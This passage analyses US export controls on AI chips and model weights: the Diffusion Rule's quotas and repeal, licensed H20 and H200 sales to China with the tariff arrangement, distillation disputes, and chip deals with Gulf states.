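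A "national" authorisation was open to companies from anywhere outside the embargoed group. It set a limit for each company in each country, which rose every quarter until 2027:

| Period | Limit per company per country (TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
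| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS set these limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Several authorised operators could work in the same country, so with two at their limits, Poland could have had 640,000 H100s in 2027, in addition to the 50,000 in its national quota. A middle-group country could therefore build on a large scale if its operators accepted American security conditions and stayed a generation behind.

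The "universal" authorisation let companies headquartered in the allied group build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group without seeking approval for each one. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their total computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

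An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s would therefore have had to keep 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full allowance. The limits were shares of the company's total, so it could expand abroad only as fast as it expanded overall. A company that could not get enough electricity in the United States would have had to slow its foreign construction too.

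### The licence for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust during training. BIS argued that rivals could often find a model's design in published research or work it out themselves, but could not use the model without its weights. Anyone with the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with tasks such as making a biological weapon.

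The rule therefore added entry 4E091 to the control list to cover the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not published. BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

An H100 performs about 400 trillion operations a second at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. A cluster of 50,000 would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months, so a middle-group country that put its whole quota into one cluster could have trained a model at the threshold. A buyer with 1,700 H100s would have needed almost five years to do the same.

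BIS would normally refuse a licence to export the weights to recipients outside the allied group. Companies from allied countries could store the weights anywhere outside the embargoed group without a licence if they met set security standards. An American cloud company could have run a controlled model in its own data centre in Brazil, but not given the weights to a Brazilian company.

The same restriction applied to some foreign models. BIS wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule that extended US jurisdiction to weights trained abroad on controlled American chips. A French developer that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips would have needed US government permission to give the weights to the same Brazilian company.

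BIS did not apply the controls to open-weight models. It knew of none trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now, since small companies could build products on open models and independent researchers could study their safety. Developers could train an open model further without a licence, as long as the extra training did not exceed 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher.

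The exemption also affected closed models. BIS did not control a closed model that was less capable than the best open one, because an adversary would have no reason to steal it. The controls would therefore have shrunk each time a developer, even a Chinese one, published a stronger open model. This spared American companies restrictions on technology freely available elsewhere, but it let foreign developers partly determine the rule's reach.

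### The case for the rule

BIS had found that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A worldwide licence requirement would have let officials see where large numbers of chips were going and attach conditions before the chips left. It would also have reduced the incentive to move purchases between countries in the middle group, since they would all have faced the same terms.

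The rule was also meant to delay the spread of the strongest models. If the largest clusters stayed in the United States and allied countries, the government would have time to study each generation, and developers could improve their safeguards before other countries could train something similar. That argument depends on the delay being long enough, and BIS planned for authorised operators in the middle group to be only about a year behind.

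The quotas also gave Washington bargaining power. To get more chips, a government could offer security assurances, and a company could accept inspections and cybersecurity standards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule in 2025 and asked BIS to lower the limit for orders without a licence, because smugglers could split a large purchase into small ones.

### Objections from companies and governments

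Nvidia objected that the rule would put ordinary data-centre hardware under government control worldwide and weaken the American companies that made it. The company had an interest in selling to as many countries as possible. Its immediate losses might have been small, though, because buyers in the United States and allied countries were already competing for its chips. The greater risk was that customers elsewhere would look for other suppliers.

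Microsoft made that argument in February 2025, saying that countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland would doubt whether they could rely on American technology and might turn to China. China could not have replaced American supply at the time. Huawei's expected output for 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s, would fill fewer than 18 national quotas even if Huawei exported all of it.

Microsoft's point is stronger over a longer period. BIS had set no quotas for the years after 2027, but a data centre takes years to plan and its owner expects to replace its chips several times. A government deciding whose technology to build on would have had to guess what a future American administration would allow.

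Morrison Foerster reported that European officials also feared the rule would limit their access to chips. The rule divided the EU, so a German company could not have used the ordinary exemption for allies to install its own chips in a Polish data centre, although the two countries share a single market. It would have needed a licence or a universal authorisation. The risk of smuggling across the EU's open internal borders does not explain why BIS trusted Spain and not Portugal.

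The quotas also did not account for how many chips a country could use or how likely it was to divert them. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same quota as Malta, which has about half a million. A uniform quota was, however, simple to administer and avoided publicly ranking friendly governments.

### Non-enforcement and removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and that it would write a replacement. The Trump administration then negotiated chip sales with individual governments, beginning with the Gulf states.

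BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day. One warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the necessary licence. Another explained when a company might need a licence to let Chinese developers train models on American chips, chiefly if it knew the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The third listed signs of diversion, such as a buyer that could not confirm its data centre had enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered.

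The guidance set no quotas and relied on what sellers knew about their customers. This was much easier for honest companies to comply with, but it gave BIS less information, because a seller that noticed nothing suspicious had no need to contact the agency.

The Diffusion Rule itself remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was legally a rule. If it was, the Commerce Department should have sent it to Congress, which can use a fast procedure to reject new rules. The department replied that it had only begun a process and taken no final action.

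GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepted that argument for the planned repeal but not for the decision to stop enforcement. The department had told its staff to ignore the Diffusion Rule for everyone, with no further step to come, so GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that this policy was itself a rule and that the department had to submit it to Congress. GAO cannot strike down a policy. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

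The delay also cast doubt on the 2023 licence requirement for sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, and companies asked whether the promise not to enforce the rule also covered the requirement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS confirmed only in 2026 that the requirement still applied, so for about a year a seller could have claimed to be unsure about one of the main controls on Chinese purchases outside China.

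BIS had meanwhile drafted a replacement. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as a "more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access to chips. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, several of the licence exceptions and the entry for model weights. It kept the exception for chip development and manufacturing, as well as the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, so the agency may still revise the text.

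Poland no longer has a quota, and an ordinary Polish company can buy any number of H100s without a licence. The November rule introduced a licence requirement for most sales to some other members of the former middle group, such as Malaysia and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion.

### How capability spreads without chips

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes the model available in every country at once. DeepSeek did this with V3 and R1, and American export controls cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. The Trump administration has treated open models mainly as an opportunity. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish them, partly so that other countries would build on American models instead of Chinese ones.

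Users still need chips to run an open model after downloading it. A small laboratory can use one for research on a few servers, but a company serving millions of customers needs a large data centre. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a country uses an open model, even though they cannot stop people there from downloading it.

Theft could spread closed models in the same way. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive or transfer in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. BIS cited this ease of copying as a reason to presume denial of license applications for weights, since a single leak could be permanent.

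An export licence requirement does not itself prevent theft, so the control on model weights would have worked indirectly, by restricting where companies could keep copies and setting security standards for protecting them. Its removal ended those standards for models stored abroad, although the government can still attach conditions when it licenses chips for a foreign data centre. The control had little bearing on theft inside the United States, where many of the most valuable copies are kept.

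Distillation requires no access to the weights. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers can include worked solutions, computer code or judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions, but American companies generally forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build a competing model.

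In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to the House committee on China.

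These figures come from a competitor that also campaigns for tighter chip controls, and they count exchanges without measuring how much the companies' models improved. DeepSeek's share looks too small to explain its success. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, DeepSeek would have collected about 300 million tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion it reported using to train V3. Well-chosen answers can still be valuable late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be a lot of data for that purpose.

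Training on such answers takes very little computing power. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens. Developers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of tokens by six and by the number of parameters active for each token, which is 37 billion for V3. The result is about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold in the Diffusion Rule. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using for V3 could do this training in about two and a half hours.

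Distillation does not remove the need for chips, because the developer must first train a capable base model that can learn from another model's answers. Improving the model afterwards by trial and error can also take a great deal of computing power. But distillation lets a company skip some of the costly experiments that its American rivals had to run, which weakens the link between computing power and a model's ability that the weights control relied on.

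The Diffusion Rule would not have prevented it. BIS deliberately placed no new limits on using the strongest models through applications or programming interfaces, which let customers' software send requests to a model. It regarded such access as a safe way for other countries to benefit from American AI while the weights stayed in secure data centres. But a foreign company can also use these interfaces to collect training data.

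Developers have also set their own restrictions. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from China or other unsupported countries. The ownership rule resembles the headquarters test in the chip controls, but Anthropic enforces it through its terms of service and by closing accounts.

The US government has so far responded to distillation mainly with investigations and warnings. The House committee on China concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models. A year later, the White House science office accused organisations, most of them Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and offered to share information with American developers.

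Under a licence requirement for access to the strongest models, distillation would be harder to spot than a large chip order. BIS can ask a seller about an order for thousands of chips, but the accounts that Anthropic identified averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a software company could send in a day. A developer therefore cannot detect distillation by volume alone and has to look for accounts that act together.

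## Licensed sales of H20 and H200 chips to China

While the Trump administration was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, it changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. That summer it allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and in December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200. BIS then approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but China let in only a small number, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

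### How the government stopped and released the H20

In April 2025, BIS stopped sales of the H20 to China by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It did not change its published thresholds, because it can impose a licence requirement on a single exporter without publishing a rule. Nvidia had already built up stock for Chinese customers and took a $4.5 billion charge.

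In July, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best ones. The decision was also part of a trade negotiation in which the United States wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets.

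In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

The deal was worth little because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, out of total revenue of $57 billion, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). A 15 per cent share of those H20 sales would have been about $7.5 million.

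On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue (JD Supra, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the decision.

### What the H20, H200 and B300 can do

The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, but only 20 per cent more memory bandwidth.

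| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 96 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 141 |
| B300 (Blackwell generation) | about 56,000 | 8,000 | 288 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 | none |

Arithmetic speed matters most in training, because the chips process large batches of data at once. A training run that takes 30 days on a cluster of H200s would take about 200 days on the same number of H20s and about 13 days on the same number of B300s, if all ran at the same share of their peak speed. The B300's advantage in training is smaller than its TPP suggests, because its TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic and developers more often train at 8 or 16 bits.

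To generate each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits take up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of them about 57 times a second, an H200 69 times and a B300 114 times, which sets a rough upper limit on tokens per second for one user. The H20 is therefore nearly as good as the H200 at this task. The H200's lead grows when it serves many users together, because it then does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights, or when it processes long documents.

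The H20 is mainly useful for running trained models. The H200 can also train large models, so allowing its sale was a much bigger concession than allowing the H20's. The B300 does both faster and has more memory, so large models fit on fewer chips.

### Conditions for selling the H200

Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications case by case for chips that were already on sale in the United States and fall below both limits in the table. The AMD MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, only just qualifies. BIS expected the change to add 100 licence applications a year.

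An exporter has to meet several conditions to avoid a presumption of denial:

- **Supply:** Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- **Volume:** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the TPP of that product shipped for use in the United States since its launch.
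- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment, on US soil, to confirm the chips' specifications.
- **Customers:** The buyer may not be a military user or give one remote access. It must screen its own customers and describe the site's physical security, and the exporter must name any intended remote users from China and seven other places.

For example, if American customers had received one million H200s since the chip's launch, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. The rule's introduction states the limit in units instead of TPP, which gives the same result for a single chip model. The limit is loosest for older products with a long sales record in the United States.

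The supply condition covers the factories that make processors but not high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is also scarce. An H200 sold to China could therefore use memory needed for an American customer's chip, even if it took no processor capacity away.

Another condition requires the exporter to verify that companies renting out the chips, and their customers, will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company from publishing the weights of a model it trained on rented H200s, and many Chinese developers publish their weights. BIS would struggle to enforce the condition, because a published model does not show which chips its developer used.

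The customer conditions are also hard to check. American officials cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without Beijing's cooperation, so they depend heavily on what the buyer tells the exporter. Yet the rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to install H200s in countries such as Malaysia, where American officials might be able to inspect them more easily. BIS may have been more worried there about smuggling and evasion through foreign subsidiaries.

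### How the 25 per cent payment works

The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped to China from another country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, where the government charges a tariff on arrival, before sending them to China.

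Trump imposed the tariff in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the day after BIS issued the rule. The tariff is 25 per cent of the value of imported chips that fall within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth. One range covers the H200 and the other covers the MI325X. The B300, the stronger chip that American companies are buying, falls outside both ranges and is not subject to the tariff.

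The proclamation exempts chips for most uses in the United States, including large data centres, research, start-ups and government. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, describes the measure as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States". The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can normally claim when they re-export goods.

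If Nvidia declares a value of $30,000 for an H200 on arrival, it owes a tariff of $7,500. The chip then goes to the testing laboratory and on to China, and Nvidia cannot reclaim the tariff. The tariff is based on the declared import value, so the government would receive less than 25 per cent of the final sale price if Nvidia added a margin after import.

This arrangement is easier to defend in court than the 15 per cent share agreed in August 2025. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and Congress has prohibited fees for considering an export licence. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, and that chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China never left an American state. The defence that the payment was a charge for a government service looks weak. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck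 down a harbour tax on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, which had little to do with how much an exporter used the port. A percentage of chip revenue similarly has little to do with how much a company uses a government service.

The government can describe the tariff as a tax on imports. Trump imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Critics can reply that it is in effect an export tax, because the H200s enter the country only to satisfy the export rule and most chips that stay are exempt. It is also odd to treat the H200s as a threat to national security when they enter the country, since they soon leave again.

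However, the exemptions leave out some domestic uses. They define a US data centre as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so a company importing H200s for a smaller site might have to pay the tariff. This supports the government's argument that the tariff is more than a charge on exports. Someone would also have to be willing to bring a legal challenge, and Nvidia had good reason to prefer paying 25 per cent to losing the sales.

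### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell China 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them on 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). In one application, Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent.

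EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers, here grouped with their subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
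| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

These entries total 572,000 chips. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS capped how many chips each supplier could sell to one buyer, although the January rule contains no such limit.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) criticised BIS for approving sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The list, which also includes Baidu and BYD, mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not itself prohibit exports. The export rule defines military users separately. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee also said some intermediaries in Nvidia's applications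 might be fronts for smuggling, based on public reports about the risk of diversion.

### Few deliveries, then a halt

The records date from 11 May 2026, when every approved licence was marked "Approved, not shipped". Deliveries had begun by 14 July. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that day that "very few" H200s and equivalent chips had gone to China and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

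Beijing was a large part of the reason. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, White House AI adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). According to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, by July 2026 Chinese officials were telling companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to run their trained models on Chinese chips.

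Reuters also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. At least 300,000 of the chips BIS had approved by May came from AMD, so it had approved no more than about 580,000 from Nvidia.

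Nvidia's sales do not explain such a large stock either. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. BIS may have approved more chips after May, and Nvidia may not have counted all of them as sold. The stock could also include chips from unofficial suppliers, or Reuters' sources could have overestimated its size.

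The tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would have been up to $600 million. The sales were equal to about 2 per cent of the $108 billion in total revenue that Nvidia had forecast for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had no plans to resume. Huang had resigned the week before. Kress gave no reason, but the company had just set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The chips waiting in Hong Kong may also have made further shipments pointless.

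The January rule is still in force, so Nvidia could start shipping again under its existing licences. The administration has sent mixed signals about whether it would welcome that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that Trump had made clear that China should not receive Nvidia chips above the H100 (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The H200 beats the H100 only on memory, so whether it counts as "above" depends on the measure. After the House committee published the licensing records, Bessent said that no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were needed (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Some members of Congress want a stricter law.

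### Reports of pressure on BIS staff

Kessler pressed BIS staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the allegations but included no reply from Kessler or the Commerce Department.

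The department did respond to the licensing records, which came out the same day. It said it based its H200 decisions on the January rule, which imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Its response did not address whether Kessler pressured staff.

Approving a licence over another department's objection can be proper, because that department can appeal. Pressure from the head of BIS would be more serious if it stopped staff from examining an application properly or prevented an appeal. The released records cannot show whether it did, because they end in May and the reported pressure may have come later.

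### Dependence or extra computing power

In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026), Kessler defended the January rule by saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang argued that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese developers already write much of their software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes time and money. If they stay with Nvidia, Huawei will have less revenue and fewer skilled users to help it improve, and Washington will be able to threaten to cut off supplies.

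Opponents answer that China is short of computing power, and that selling it H200s relieves the shortage now in return for an uncertain advantage later. The effect would depend on how many chips reach China. Zakaria estimated China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as about 1.3.

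| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Share of Zakaria's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 2026, at $30,000 a chip | 80,000 | 3 per cent |
| Beijing's reported limit | below 200,000 | below 7 per cent |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 21 per cent |
| BIS approvals by May 2026 | about 1 million | about 36 per cent |
| Companies' requests by May 2026 | at least 3.4 million | at least 120 per cent |

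The approved chips would provide more computing power than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They also come with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the component that most limits Huawei's production. Measuring them in H100-equivalents therefore understates their value for running models.

Some of these chips might replace computing power that Chinese companies would have smuggled in or rented. That would make the net gain smaller, and the US government would at least know who had bought the chips. But unofficial supply does not seem to meet demand. Reuters reported that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The United States can also cut off rented capacity abroad more easily than it can disable chips in China.

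Whether the sales hold Huawei back depends on whether Chinese companies buy H200s instead of Huawei's chips or in addition to them. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H200 purchases mostly add to China's total supply of AI chips. Competition from Nvidia might still lower Huawei's prices, and that competition would matter more once Huawei could make more chips than its customers wanted.

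The argument about software is stronger for training, where Huawei's chips have caused Chinese developers the most trouble. But those developers already use Nvidia's software on smuggled, rented and older chips, and they are still buying Nvidia products that comply with the controls. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. H200 sales may therefore do little to increase Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia's software.

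Beijing is trying to get more computing power without becoming more dependent on US chips. It can relieve a shortage by allowing some H200s for training, and guarantee customers for Huawei by steering companies towards Chinese chips for running models. The sales would slow Huawei more if China fully opened its market, but Chinese officials have refused to do so.

A threat to cut off supply also has limits, because Washington can withhold only future deliveries, and chips that have already arrived can keep working for years. When it withheld the H20 in April 2025, it gave Chinese companies a reason to find another supplier. Later policy changes, followed by Nvidia's own halt, make it risky for a Chinese company to plan a data centre around American chips, even when both governments allow the purchase.

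## Chip deals with Gulf states and the American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration has tried to increase exports of AI chips to countries other than China. It negotiates with one government at a time, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries the same quota. It has promised large quantities of chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In return, it has sought investment in the United States, security measures and, from the UAE, an end to AI cooperation with China. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad.

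### The five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it, and American companies will help run it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will use nuclear, solar and gas power, and its computing capacity is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

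Five gigawatts would support about 2.25 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have the computing power of about 8 million H100s. That is nearly three times the total that Zakaria estimates is available to China. But the campus will take years to fill, and the rest of the world will add many chips in the meantime.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement between the United States and the UAE would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest.

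The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). According to a May 2025 White House fact sheet, the UAE would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

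### Chips approved for the Gulf

The first large approvals for Gulf companies came on 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. The Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) put the value at roughly $1 billion, or about $29,000 a chip. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two B300 processors, but that price suggests the department counted single processors.

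In May 2025, Saudi Arabia had promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and it raised the figure to almost $1 trillion during the November visit. Humain planned to install many more chips than its licence covered. Nvidia had said in May that Humain would start with 18,000 GB300s and install several hundred thousand chips over five years.

A third Gulf agreement followed a year later. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set a limit of 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's state AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar run by American companies.

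| Agreement or approval | Chips | H100-equivalents, if all are B300s | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, preliminary agreement | 500,000 a year | 1.8 million a year | 1,100 megawatts for each year's chips |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 124,000 | 78 megawatts |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 124,000 | 78 megawatts |
| Qatar, through 2028 | 300,000 | 1.1 million | 670 megawatts |

The approval for G42 was close to the 100,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let a vetted operator install in one country by the end of 2025, but the preliminary UAE agreement covered far more.

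These figures are upper limits, and there is little public information about deliveries. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and that new licences let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together, the two quantities equal about 26,000 H100s by TPP. For Qatar, *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), an article by the software company iFynx, found no confirmed sale as of 7 December 2026.

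The security terms are also hard to assess. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but gave no details. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the conditions to Bloomberg. The Qatar agreement covers physical access, remote access and checks on customers, but the details have not been published either.

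### Sales to the UAE without a licence

In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licences for the main chip buyers in the UAE. It moved the country from group D:4 to A:5, which consists mostly of NATO members and other allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export-control regimes. Saudi Arabia is not in A:5, so Humain still needs licences.

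BIS kept a general licence requirement for advanced chips sent to the UAE. But under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these buyers can receive them without a licence, and BIS set no limit on the number:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and their subsidiaries.

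Sellers must still check for prohibited uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice. If the two have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to keep the approval. BIS did not explain in the rule what would make G42 a US company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, and registering the company in the United States would not by itself end his control.

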